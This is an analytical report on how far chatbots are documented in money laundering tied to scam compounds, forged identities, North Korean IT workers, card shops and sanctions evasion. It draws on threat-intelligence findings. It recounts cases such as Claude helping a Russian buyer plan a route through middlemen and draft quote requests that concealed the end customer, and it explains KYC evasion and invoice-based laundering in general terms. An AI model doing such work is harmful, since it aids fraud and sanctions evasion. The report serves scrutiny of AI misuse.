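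If a manager asked ChatGPT to check that the broker in the earlier example had delivered the full $8,500, that would be administration. It would help the boss and the broker keep working together, but it wouldn't make the money harder to trace. Asking for an invoice that described the $8,500 as income from software sales would be laundering, because the invoice would give the money a false origin. OpenAI reports neither request from Poipet or Myanmar. The legal distinction may be less clear, since some countries also treat knowingly possessing criminal proceeds as laundering, and a prosecutor there might charge even a bookkeeper who only did administration.

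The software products that 007TG recommended included a service that issued virtual payment cards in bulk for deposits and money transfers. A crew could use such cards to move proceeds or to pay for office expenses such as advertisements and phone numbers. Di Girolamo does not describe any AI in the card service.

Documents from inside scam compounds could settle some of these questions, and journalists sometimes obtain them. In WBUR's *How a whistleblower risked his life to reveal the inner workings* (2026), Andy Greenberg of Wired discussed a man in a Laos compound who contacted him to leak internal documents. Reuters' *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026) describes rent statements that reporters found at an abandoned site in Cambodia, some of them showing gangs in arrears, and a document containing details of a cryptocurrency wallet. The rent statements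 concern administration, but investigators could trace the wallet, and the blockchain analysis firm Crystal Intelligence found that it had interacted with gambling sites and cash-conversion services. Those contacts don't prove laundering, but they do concern where money went. A wallet address or account number in a ChatGPT log could similarly connect a scam office's bookkeeping to the movement of its money, but OpenAI has published no such details from Poipet or the Myanmar centre.

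## Chatbots in opening accounts and passing identity checks

Launderers use up accounts quickly because banks freeze them when a victim complains or when the bank notices large sums passing straight through an account with no history. In a hypothetical case, a broker who can put three $10,000 payments through each account before the bank freezes it would need 20 new accounts a month, plus a few spares, to handle 60 such payments a month.

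A broker can pay a mule for the use of a genuine account, open one in the name of a real person who knows nothing about it, or invent a customer. A mule can show the bank his own passport and face, so the broker's main problem is finding a mule. If the identity is stolen or invented, someone has to get past the identity check that a bank or exchange makes before opening an account, known as a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

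Good evidence shows that criminals use AI to get past identity checks, but most of it concerns generated images. In the cases that involve a chatbot, nobody has published evidence tracing the chatbot's work to laundered money.

### What a bank checks

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, described these checks in an alert about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake media made with AI. A US bank may ask a new customer for an unexpired government document with a photograph, such as a passport or driving licence. It must also understand why the customer wants the account, and it monitors for suspicious transactions afterwards. FinCEN also recommends live checks, in which the applicant must respond by audio or video.

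A false applicant therefore has up to four things to fake, and a language model is much more useful for some than for others:

| What the bank checks | What the applicant needs | What a language model could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A convincing image of a passport or licence | Little, unless the chatbot also generates images |
| Face | A matching photograph, and sometimes live video | Very little, since this takes image, video or face-swap tools |
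| Personal data | Details that agree with each other and with outside records | Invented details, but not a matching record |
| Plausible story | A reason for the account and a source of income | The whole text, in the bank's language |

A language model can make up an address and a date of birth that fit together, but it can't add the invented person to a government database. Criminals often get around this by mixing real details with false ones to create what FinCEN calls a synthetic identity.

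Some chatbots can also make images, and the Poipet network used ChatGPT to forge passports. Language models can write code too, so a criminal can use one to build a shop that sells identities or stolen cards. In the documented cases from this part of the trade, criminals used Claude mostly for programming.

### Generated documents and faces

FinCEN's alert of 13 November 2024 links AI-made identities to laundering more directly than any of the chatbot cases do. From 2023 into 2024, banks sent FinCEN a growing number of suspicious activity reports describing suspected deepfakes. FinCEN analysed the reports and found that criminals had opened accounts under false identities suspected to have been made with generative AI, and had used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds.

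Those frauds included online scams, cheque and credit card fraud, loan fraud, and scams in which the victim authorizes the payment, as the woman who sent $10,000 to the fake investment platform did. Criminals also used some accounts as funnel accounts, which collect deposits from many places for other members of a network to withdraw elsewhere.

In these cases, the evidence of laundering is probably stronger than the evidence that AI was used. A bank can see what an account received and where the money went next, but it usually has to infer how the customer made the fake passport. Banks often spotted the fakes only when they rechecked the account-opening documents, sometimes because they had already noticed suspicious activity in the account. An employee might notice that the face in the photograph looked decades younger than the date of birth implied. A reverse image search might find the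 same face in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits, which is strong evidence that AI generated it.

Live checks can expose a forgery that looks fine as a still image. FinCEN warns that applicants may try to avoid these checks by claiming repeated technical problems, or may use webcam software to show a recording. These signs aren't conclusive, because honest customers can also have bad connections.

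FinCEN does not give the number of accounts, the sums laundered or the names of the AI tools. Its definition of a deepfake includes text, but the fakes it describes in account opening are documents, photographs and videos. It reports no case of an applicant with a forged licence asking a chatbot to help explain his income, though this may well have happened.

Criminals could also buy ready-made forgeries. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026) that Yurii Nazarenko, a 27-year-old Ukrainian who ran the website OnlyFake, had pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents. His customers paid in cryptocurrency and chose from documents including driving licences for all 50 US states, US passports, Social Security cards and passports from about 56 other countries. They could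 make the forgeries look like scans or photographs taken on a table, which suited them to banks and exchanges that accept uploaded pictures.

OnlyFake's customers generated at least 10,000 documents between about 2021 and 2024. Nazarenko, who offered discounted packages of up to 1,000 documents, agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Someone opening a single account would not need 1,000 identities, so some customers were presumably professionals, though they could have been resellers.

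Prosecutors said the documents allowed people to get around KYC checks and launder money. *'OnlyFake' Website Operator Cops To $1.2M ID Fraud Scheme* (Brush, 2026) reports that they also said the site catered to money launderers. But the prosecutors' announcement doesn't identify any customer who laundered money, any account opened with a forged document or any money that passed through such an account. Nazarenko pleaded guilty to document fraud, not to laundering.

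It is also unclear how much AI the site used. Thubron recalls in *US arrests OnlyFake operator* that OnlyFake advertised "neural networks" and that the news outlet 404 Media got convincing documents from it within minutes in early 2024. Prosecutors did not mention AI in their announcement. The advertising may have been accurate, but ordinary software can also put a name and a photograph into a template. Either way, customers ordered pictures from a menu and did not need a chatbot. OnlyFake was also taking money from about 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

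Nazarenko faced a maximum sentence of 15 years. On 26 June 2026 the judge imposed a sentence of the year already spent in jail, Brush (2026) reported in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

That November, Cox (2026) reported in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* that North Koreans had come to Nazarenko as customers, and Antipov (2026) reported in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* Nazarenko's account of how the forgeries reached North Korean IT workers. These workers are especially relevant here because Anthropic had already found North Korean IT workers using Claude.

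### North Korean workers with invented careers

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes many Claude accounts involved in this fraud. Anthropic traced some of them through public reporting and information from partners.

The workers first used Claude to invent a persona. It generated consistent professional backgrounds, technical portfolios and career histories, and it explained cultural references. Anthropic illustrates this with simulated prompts, including one that asks for an example of a home location in Greater Sydney and an Australian phone number. The workers then had Claude tailor CVs to job advertisements, write cover letters, prepare interview answers and help during coding tests.

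This is the "plausible story" from the table, told to an employer instead of a bank. It was a small part of the activity, though. Anthropic found that about 80% of the workers' Claude use was consistent with already having a job. Sorted by subject, the use looked like this:

| Subject | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|
| Building the parts of websites and apps that users see | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
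| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Server-side programming | 3% |

Programming makes up 90% of this table, more than the 80% that Anthropic associates with active employment. Some of the code could have been for portfolios or entry tests, but Anthropic does not explain the difference.

Anthropic concludes that the workers depended completely on AI and did not appear able to write code or communicate professionally without it. The simulated prompts make this plausible, since one asks what a smiley means and another asks how to use Outlook. But it is a strong conclusion to draw from chatbot logs, because people also ask chatbots to do things they could do more slowly themselves, and Anthropic couldn't see the work these workers did without Claude. North Korea also ran these schemes before it had such tools, using workers it had trained for years.

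Chatbots could still help the regime a great deal. If it no longer has to train each worker for years, it can place more of them. Anthropic also thinks each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once, but it doesn't report how many jobs each worker held before or holds now.

Anthropic cites FBI assessments that operations using these false identities earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the weapons programmes of North Korea, which is under sanctions. That figure is not an estimate of what the users of the banned Claude accounts earned.

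Whether this counts as laundering depends on the part of the scheme. A company that pays a fictitious Australian doesn't know who is really getting the money, and launderers also hide recipients. The payment looks like ordinary wages from the start, so the schemers have less need to invent an origin for it. But the documented uses of Claude were for getting and keeping the jobs. Anthropic does not report which accounts received the wages, how the money reached North Korea or whether anyone asked Claude about moving it.

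People still supply some of the identities. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Ukrainian sentenced to 5 years in prison*, Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv provided stolen identities to North Korean IT workers, who used them to get into dozens of US companies. He pleaded guilty in November 2025 and agreed to give up over $1.4 million seized from him and his accomplices. A chatbot can't produce the real record behind a stolen identity, but it can help the worker give that identity a suitable work history.

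### Identities and accounts in bulk

Anthropic's 2025 report also describes a service that sold synthetic identities, which seem well suited to money laundering. Anthropic found that the service was operational and that the person who launched it had used Claude for "various components" of its infrastructure, but it published very little else about the case.

The more detailed text under the case describes software for checking stolen credit cards. It repeats, word for word, the text for a separate card store in the same report, probably because of an editing error. There is therefore no specific information about what Claude did. It could have written the website, the code that processed orders or the details of the invented people. Anthropic does not describe the customers, report any account they opened, or connect the service with laundering. Customers could have wanted the identities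 for other purposes, such as loan fraud.

A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is closer to what a launderer needs. The company investigated a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. He ran what the company calls a "fraud account factory", in which bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and passed the sign-up controls, including automated identity checks. He kept the verified accounts for later operations.

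A system like this could easily open twenty accounts a month if it worked reliably, but Anthropic does not say how many accounts there were or how the bots passed the identity checks. The later operations could have involved laundering, fake sales on the marketplaces or something else. The criminal used AI extensively to break into computer systems, but Anthropic does not specify what Claude contributed to the account factory, and bots can fill in forms without a language model.

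He also used other people's genuine identity checks. His victims completed a real KYC check with their own documents through imitation verification sites, which passed their information to the real service. Meanwhile, he captured copies of the documents and access to the verified session, which he then used to enter the service and reach its data.

This method does not require a forged passport or generated face, because the victim supplies real ones. A launderer could use a stolen session to receive money under someone else's name, but Anthropic reports only access to the service and its data. Again, Anthropic does not say which part of the work Claude did.

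### Shops for stolen cards

A stolen card lets a criminal spend the cardholder's money but doesn't give him an account to receive it. Card shops therefore mainly serve theft rather than laundering. Anthropic has described two such shops whose operators used Claude.

The first, described in the 2025 report, was an invite-only web service that tested and resold stolen credit cards. Its Spanish-speaking operator maintained and improved it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Card sellers test their stock because a cancelled card is worthless to a buyer. Claude helped build software that spread the tests across three outside checking services, switched between them when one failed, and paced the requests to avoid detection.

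Anthropic says this sort of system would typically require a team of skilled developers. That is a plausible judgement about the code, but Anthropic had no comparison with what the operator could have built without the chatbot. It also does not report how many cards he sold or what buyers did with them.

Anthropic found the second shop while investigating suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One French-speaking affiliate ran a shop for stolen card records on a website that imitated the French national police. The records included cardholders' personal details, and buyers could see the victims' addresses on an interactive map.

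He also ran a searchable service built from several French data breaches. One set of about 400,000 records from a telecoms or internet provider included bank account numbers. A criminal could use these to impersonate a customer more convincingly, but knowing an account number doesn't give control of the account.

The affiliate kept developing the card shop during the roughly three weeks when the attackers were using a stolen key to an AI service. Such a key lets software use a model at the key owner's expense, and Anthropic says the keys in these attacks came from its customers' systems. Anthropic's report does not specify which parts of the shop Claude wrote.

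Neither case includes evidence of laundering. Both sellers would have had criminal income to hide if their shops made money, and a buyer could have used stolen cards to purchase goods for resale. Anthropic does not trace the sellers' income or the buyers' purchases.

### Recruiting mules

There appears to be no published case of a chatbot writing an advertisement for money mules or coaching a mule. AI developers have documented many other deceptive job offers, some of which look like mule advertisements at first.

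Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the case closest to mule recruitment. Scammers posed as hiring managers from real companies and approached job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. They asked Claude to make their poorly written messages sound as if a native English speaker had written them. Claude also helped them develop the recruitment story and write interview questions.

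The scammers wanted applicants' personal information, but Anthropic did not confirm that they got any. They could have used names, addresses and copies of documents to try to open accounts, but Anthropic doesn't report that purpose. In that case the applicants would have been victims of identity theft rather than money mules, who lend their own accounts, though recruiters may deceive them about the reason.

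The job offers in the published cases differ mainly in what happens to the money:

| Offer | What the recruit does | Where the money goes | Documented chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scam | Does trivial online work, then pays a fee | From the recruit to the scammers | ChatGPT wrote and translated messages |
| Compound job at Poipet | Chats with victims | From the compound to the recruit, as wages less deductions | Users created advertisements with ChatGPT |
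| Fake hiring manager | Gives personal information | No payment reported | Claude improved messages and wrote interview questions |
| Money mule | Receives other people's money and forwards it | Through the recruit's account to the launderers | No published case found |

A mule recruiter wants the use of an account, so he has to ask which bank the recruit uses, agree a commission and explain how to pass the money on. Some of the advertisements that Chainalysis collected also warned account holders about the legal consequences. Such a warning would make no sense in a task scam, such as an offer to pay for TikTok likes, where the messages lead up to a fee because the scammer is after the recruit's savings.

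It can be hard to tell a scam victim from a money mule. The fake-job network Wrong Number asked recruits to send cryptocurrency to a "merchant" and wait for reimbursement. A recruit who spent his own money and never got it back was a victim. If the network had reimbursed him with another victim's money, which OpenAI does not report, he would have been working as a mule, perhaps without knowing it.

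The lack of a published case of chatbot use in mule recruitment is only weak evidence that recruiters avoid chatbots. A chatbot's developer could miss the practice, since an advertisement for a part-time "payments assistant" may look like any other job offer. Recruiters could use a chatbot to write to people in several languages, as task scammers already do, but they may not need to, because many mules come through acquaintances and advertisers can copy each other's templates.

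Coaching would be even harder to recognize, because a mule who asks a chatbot how to explain a $10,000 deposit to his bank may type much the same question as someone who has just sold a car.

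## Chatbots in moving and disguising the money

Criminals launder money in the strict sense when they move a victim's payment on from the mule's account and hide its trail. There appears to be no well-documented case of a chatbot helping them do this with scam proceeds. In the closest cases, criminals used language models to steal cryptocurrency, extort companies or hide where goods were going.

### Who does the work now

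Chainalysis published the best-known estimates of this trade in January 2026. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 active wallets, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The networks therefore handled about $44 million a day, or roughly $9 million per wallet over the year. Criminals laundered $10 billion in cryptocurrency in 2020, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*.

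The networks take in money from a wide range of crimes, not only scams, according to Chainalysis researchers quoted in Security Boulevard's *Fast-Growing Chinese Crime Networks Launder 20% of Illicit Crypto* (2026). Estimates of the total vary a lot. A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites both the $16 billion and a finding by a rival firm, TRM Labs, that the networks had processed over $100 billion. A gap that large can arise if one firm attributes more wallets to the networks, covers a longer period or counts the same money each time it changes hands.

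Kim (2026) reports in *Chinese-Language Networks Now Drive 20% of Crypto Money Laundering* that money flowing into the networks grew 7,325 times faster than money flowing into exchanges. The networks had only a handful of active wallets a few years ago, so almost any growth would produce an enormous ratio.

Chainalysis distinguishes six types of service in these networks. They include running point brokers, who provide the channels through which criminal money first enters a network, and money mules, who pass it on. Informal over-the-counter traders swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money directly with customers, without a regulated exchange. Gambling services can make criminal money look like stakes and winnings. Black U services, which deal in openly tainted cryptocurrency, have grown especially fast, reaching $1 billion in 236 days.

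In the $10,000 example, the scam crew bought a package from one broker for 15%. A crew could also buy the parts separately, getting a receiving account from a running point broker, swapping the tainted tether through a Black U service and selling the result to an over-the-counter trader for cash.

A chatbot can't supply most of what the crew is paying for: somebody's bank account, a trader with enough cash, a deposit the crew can claim against if the money disappears, and people who will risk arrest. It could help with related tasks, such as translating a broker's messages to his mules, writing the code for an automatic swap or drafting an explanation for a bank. But a vendor needs the swap code only once, and many already have it.

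### Looking for AI on the blockchain

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) scored four kinds of cryptocurrency crime on how common AI was, how advanced it was and how many of five stages of the crime it had reached. Two of those stages were laundering and cashing out. The overall score was 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. Scams scored highest, and TRM Labs considers AI well established in them.

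TRM Labs found that ransomware gangs, which lock or steal victims' files and demand payment, used AI at stages from choosing targets through to negotiating. It had not yet observed AI in the on-chain laundering of ransoms, and it found no evidence of AI in laundering or cashing out drug money.

TRM Labs thinks the likely reason is that instant swaps, bridges and mixers have already automated this work, so AI adds little. The harder part is turning cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which depends on identity checks and people with accounts. That explanation should apply to scams too, since scam crews and ransomware gangs use many of the same tools once the money is on a blockchain. But scam money also passes through more banks and mules, and a chatbot would be more useful for dealing with them than for sending tether between wallets.

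TRM Labs reports no corresponding finding on the laundering of scam proceeds. It describes AI being used in scams for lists of targets, lures, deepfakes and conversations with victims. Its experts estimated the score where it couldn't measure AI use directly, so the high score for scams is little evidence of AI use in laundering.

Blockchain data don't show what software a launderer used, so TRM Labs would have to learn that from advertisements, forum posts or investigations. It would probably miss a launderer who quietly used a chatbot.

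The firm did find criminals selling AI services for the cash-out stage. Some sellers generate false identity documents for opening exchange accounts. Others defeat the live checks that an exchange may require before it releases cryptocurrency it has frozen. Their customers may already have moved the money through several wallets, so the service helps them finish laundering it. But passing a live check requires a convincing face on camera, which calls for a face-swap tool rather than a chatbot.

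A language model could be more useful for producing the document packages that TRM Labs says were sold by Novin Verify, a service linked to Iran. Besides passports and proof of address, these could include letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller, and letters in which a lawyer or accountant vouches for something. If a scam boss used a false letter from an accountant to explain where his $8,300 came from, the letter would disguise the money's origin, and it would consist almost entirely of text.

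TRM Labs attributes these packages to AI but doesn't say whether a language model wrote the letters, which a forger could also produce by filling in a template. It also doesn't identify a customer who used such a letter to launder scam proceeds, so the service is a good lead but not an observed case of laundering with a chatbot.

Even an AI system that can carry out a crime may not be able to collect the money. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent moved through a victim's systems, stole passwords and encrypted files without a person directing the technical work. According to TRM Labs, the operation had no reliable way for the victim to pay. Human gangs usually set one up in advance.

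### Claude in extortion and data theft

The cybercriminals in Anthropic's September 2026 report could often have used a launderer, but Anthropic does not describe any of them asking Claude to move money between wallets or cash it out. The closest case is that of the Russian-speaking criminal who ran the "fraud account factory". After taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, he tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid, so he may have had no proceeds to launder.

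Besides extorting victims, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates resold access to stolen accounts and AI services and stole money directly. One of them also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. Companies pay these bounties to people who report security flaws.

A bug bounty looks like honest income on a bank statement, as do coin sales in a dating app. But the affiliate wasn't laundering money, because the bounties were new money from the companies rather than existing criminal proceeds passed through them. Anthropic does not mention Claude having any part in the payments.

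Anthropic found that even when AI agents ran a break-in for hours with little supervision, the human attackers still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including how to profit from what they had stolen. This fits the reluctance to automate laundering that Gressel and colleagues found in scam compounds.

Anthropic's report uses the word "laundering" in another sense, to describe propagandists who used Claude to make government material look as though it came from independent journalists. Anyone who searches threat-intelligence reports for the word has to exclude such cases.

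### A Russian buyer and his middlemen

The case that most resembles laundering is in the same report's section on conventional weapons. Anthropic banned an account in Russia whose user described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He was buying goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Some orders cited contracts with such customers, but for others Anthropic could not confirm the final customer.

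His work had five parts:

| What he was working on | Route or customer |
|---|---|
| German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields | A distributor in China, for a Russian customer |
| Several thousand space-grade solar wafers | A supplier in China |
| Oxygen systems for aircrew | Suppliers in China |
| A contract to build a hospital | A Russian National Guard unit |
| Information technology and encryption systems | Russia's state platform for defence purchases |

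European trade controls blocked direct supply of some of the goods. The manager had Claude find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong who could obtain European products, and draft requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. The requests hid the real customer by presenting the buyer as someone working in foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation, although they asked for delivery to Russia. The manager said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work.

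Claude also helped plan the route. The manager had it reconstruct each step, and its cost, in an existing grey-import chain that ran through an unauthorized Russian distributor, an import-export firm in China and an intermediary in Hong Kong. He then used Claude to work out the markups on a chain that would take goods through other countries and obscure where they were going.

He was open with his own director about the purpose. In briefings written in Russian, Claude cited the European controls, acknowledged that direct supply was impossible and explained how the goods would travel through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

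Much of the other work was clerical. Claude and browser automation software collected prices from online marketplaces, found links for about 40 items per tender and merged the spreadsheets. The manager also used Claude to write official tender specifications and correspondence with shippers, including a request to change the recipient of an order he said had already shipped. Anthropic does not report whether any of the goods reached Russia.

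This closely resembles trade-based laundering, in which criminals move money by misstating the price, quantity or nature of goods. Suppose a scam crew has $50,000 in one country and wants it in another. Its company abroad exports phones worth $100,000 but sends an invoice for $150,000. The importing company pays the invoice with $100,000 of ordinary money and $50,000 from victims. The crew's company can now show the whole sum as income from selling phones.

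In the Russian case, the markup is the middlemen's fee. Suppose a German instrument costs $10,000 and two middlemen each add 20%, so the Russian customer pays $14,400. The extra $4,400 pays them for their work and for keeping his name off the original order. He would rather pay less, whereas a trade-based launderer needs the inflated price because the difference is the money he is trying to move.

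The manager was hiding where the goods were going. Anthropic does not describe the payments, and nothing in its account suggests that the money came from scams or any other crime. The case is therefore an example of export-control evasion rather than of disguising criminal proceeds. However, US law can treat sending money into or out of the country to promote certain export crimes as laundering, even if the money came from a legal source.

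It is still useful evidence of what a chatbot will do. Claude worked out a chain of companies in several countries, calculated the cost of using them and drafted letters that concealed the real customer. A trade-based launderer could use help with all of these tasks. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to detect because each request for a quote, a tender document or a list of suppliers looks mundane. A launderer's requests for an invoice and a shipping letter could look just as ordinary, so the lack of published cases doesn't rule out that developers missed some.

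### North Korean hackers and Gemini

North Korean hackers have a lot of money to launder, having taken roughly 59% of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 (Garcia, 2025). They also use some of the same services as scam crews. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis told CryptoSlate, in *Billions stolen, dozens arrested*, that they had used Huione and regional over-the-counter traders. If these hackers had a chatbot that was good at laundering, scam crews might soon hear of it.

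Google has caught several of these groups using its chatbot, Gemini. The most relevant case is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). A group that Google calls UNC1069 used Gemini to research cryptocurrency concepts, find out where wallet applications keep users' data, and write messages to deceive targets, including excuses in Spanish for rescheduling a meeting.

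The group then tried to get Gemini to write code for stealing cryptocurrency and fake software update instructions to capture people's login details. Google disabled the account.

Almost all of this concerns stealing coins rather than working out where to send them afterwards. Knowing where a wallet application stores its data, for example, may help a thief take the coins. The one ambiguous item is the research into "cryptocurrency concepts", because Google does not specify which concepts the group asked about. They could have included how a bridge or a mixer works, or the research could have been background reading for a hacker who had to pass as someone in the industry.

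Google caught two other North Korean groups using Gemini for work that came before any theft. UNC4899 used it to write code, research security flaws and improve its tools. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that UNC2970 used it to profile people at cybersecurity and defence companies, including their job roles and salaries. The group could use those profiles to write convincing messages from fake recruiters.

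In all three cases Google had direct evidence of what the hackers asked Gemini, so it has a good basis for saying that North Korean hackers use chatbots to prepare thefts. But its published descriptions of these groups don't mention moving the stolen money. The hackers may have used other tools for that, or may not have needed a chatbot because their brokers moved the money for them.

### Does regular laundering point to AI?

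Some people go further and claim that North Korea already uses AI to launder money. The summary of Cryptonewz's *North Korea’s AI-Powered Hackers Are Redefining Crypto Crime* (2025) says that AI handles reconnaissance, phishing and money laundering for small teams of state-backed hackers, but it gives no example of the laundering. The article is based on a warning from the chief cryptographer of Mysten Labs, a blockchain company. A cryptographer may be well placed to judge how hackers find flaws in code, but would not normally see how they launder what they steal.

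North Korea's laundering is regular and improving, but that does not by itself show that it involves AI. Chainalysis found that the country's hackers follow a laundering pattern lasting about 45 days. BeInCrypto reported that just over 60% of the volume moves in transfers of less than $500,000, which are smaller than other hackers typically use. Fierman said in December 2025 that North Korea's laundering was becoming more sophisticated and more effective.

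But an ordinary script could produce the same regularity. If thieves took $100 million and moved 60% of it in transfers below $500,000, they would need more than 120 transfers. Long before ChatGPT, programmers could write a simple script to divide the sum, assign each piece to a wallet and send the pieces on a timetable.

If anything, the regularity of the transfers is better evidence of a script than of a language model making the decisions, because a script follows fixed rules while a language model often gives different answers to the same question. A hacker could have asked a chatbot to write the script, but the transfers would look the same if he had written it himself.

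The 45 days could also have a human explanation. Brokers can absorb only so much stolen cryptocurrency at a time, and the hackers may wait until exchanges are watching a particular theft less closely. If they use the same brokers each time, the timetable would probably be regular.

There is good evidence that such people are involved. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* describes a 2023 US indictment of Sim Hyon-Sop, a North Korean banker, and three Chinese over-the-counter brokers. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants turned stolen cryptocurrency into dollars through exchanges and shell companies, then bought goods through front companies in Hong Kong. The proceeds can also pass through organized crime groups and cash-based systems, according to a comment in *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) from RUSI, a British defence and security think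 tank. Better software might help these people, but the improvement Fierman described could equally come from better contacts.

The coverage of two large thefts in April 2026 is a reason to be careful about inferring AI use from the sophistication of an attack. The hackers, who were probably North Korean, took almost $600 million. In Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), published that May, TRM Labs said the hackers appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. By August, TRM Labs was more cautious, writing that nobody had shown that AI generated the code behind the year's largest thefts, and that the hackers had got into both targets by deceiving people.

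These statements don't quite contradict each other, since AI could have helped choose a target without writing the code. But after months of attention from specialists, the evidence that AI was used in the thefts was still uncertain. The evidence for its use in the laundering is weaker, because the same TRM Labs report found that laundering had changed far less than the thefts had. The hackers still sent stolen ether, another cryptocurrency, through bridges, swap services that don't check identities, and deposit addresses at exchanges, often converting it to bitcoin on the way.

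### Chatbots sold to criminals

Someone would probably try to sell money launderers a chatbot if they wanted one. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language criminal forums in 2025 and found a maturing market. Sellers offered subscriptions at several prices and put advertisements in the free versions, as legitimate companies do. They advertised almost every notable product as a help with phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving up passwords or other information.

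Google sorted the advertised features by what a criminal could do with them:

| Advertised feature | Use to a criminal | Possible use in laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and images | Lures, and getting past identity checks | Opening an account |
| Malware | New or improved malicious programs | None obvious |
| Phishing support | Better messages and more recipients | Stealing access to someone's account |
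| Research | Quick summaries of a subject | Learning how a service works |
| Technical support and code | New skills and faster programming | Automating transfers |
| Finding security flaws | Breaking into systems | None obvious |

The last column is an interpretation of Google's list, not something the sellers promised. Only the first row is directly connected to a laundering task that Google mentions, and that task again depends on images. No category is specifically about moving money.

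Google's findings are some evidence that forum sellers saw little demand for a laundering chatbot. But it looked at forums in English and Russian, while the brokers who serve scam compounds mostly advertise in Chinese on Telegram. Many forum users are also hackers, who would be more interested in phishing and malware.

TRM Labs found drug buyers warning each other about darknet markets that looked AI-generated, which they took as a sign of poor security. Darknet markets are online shops that people reach through software that hides their location. DIG, a darknet search service, nevertheless added an uncensored chat function and promoted its assistant as anonymous and private. A launderer might value the privacy more than the lack of censorship, because a developer such as Anthropic can read conversations with its chatbot and ban the user.

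He may not need a special product to get answers, though, since the Russian procurement manager used Claude itself. The main obstacle for many criminals is access, particularly in countries where American developers don't offer their products.

Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but connected its customers to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. An advertisement for a chatbot therefore doesn't establish which chatbot the buyer used, and a launderer who bought this access could have mistakenly told the police that Claude helped him.

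## What blockchain data show about scam operations that buy AI tools

Some people who sell AI tools to scammers take payment in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record. A blockchain analytics firm that can identify both the seller's wallet and the scam's can see when the scam paid the seller. Using this method, Chainalysis found that scams that had visibly paid AI sellers took in 4.5 times as much on average as scams that hadn't.

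The gap is large, but AI may not have caused it. The comparison also provides little evidence about laundering with chatbots, because many of the tools aren't chatbots and it measures what scams took from victims, not how anyone hid the money afterwards.

### How the comparison works

Chainalysis starts by labelling wallets. Jacqueline Burns Koven, the firm's head of cyber threat intelligence, told a US Senate committee that a single payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims' payments and to the services the scammers use (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). In one case, Chainalysis followed a ransom paid by a captive worker in Myanmar's KK Park compound to a wallet that also held scam proceeds worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

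The yearly estimates in Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) include both wallets that the firm attributed using documented evidence and wallets that it identified with less certainty, through heuristics it calls Signals.

The firm then looks for transfers between the scam wallets and the wallets of AI sellers, who are Chinese and often trade on Telegram. Finally, it compares the income of scams that have such a link with that of scams that don't.

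Suppose the crew in the $10,000 example pays $500 in tether for face-swap software. If Chainalysis has labelled both wallets, it counts the crew as linked to an AI seller. If the crew pays by bank transfer or from a wallet the firm hasn't identified, Chainalysis counts it as unlinked, even if its workers use the software every day. Such misses are probably common, since Burns Koven says many scams buy AI tools through traditional payment channels.

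### What the sellers offer

Burns Koven lists the sellers' products as face-swap software, deepfake technologies and large language models. She doesn't break down the sales by product, so the share that came from language models is unknown.

Chatbots may make up only a small share of the AI tools that scam operations buy. OECD's *AI-Driven Crypto Scams Exploit Pig Butchering and Professional Networks* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers Chainalysis's warning about AI scams, which was based on the previous year's data. It describes the AI products on illicit marketplaces as face-changing and content-creation software. Only the content-creation software could plausibly include a chatbot. According to TRM Labs, one seller, NiMingZhe, charged about $500 for a face model for a single operator and about $3,000 for a year's deepfake package.

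Scammers also have less need to buy a chatbot from a criminal, because many compound workers already use ChatGPT. The free version leaves no payment to trace, so Chainalysis's unlinked group probably contains many scams whose workers use a chatbot all day. If chatbots are about as common in both groups, they can't explain the difference in income.

People in countries where American developers don't offer their models can pay a proxy service, which passes their requests to a model and hides where the requests came from. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that only 40 of 100 such services surveyed accepted cryptocurrency, so blockchain data would miss every payment to the other 60.

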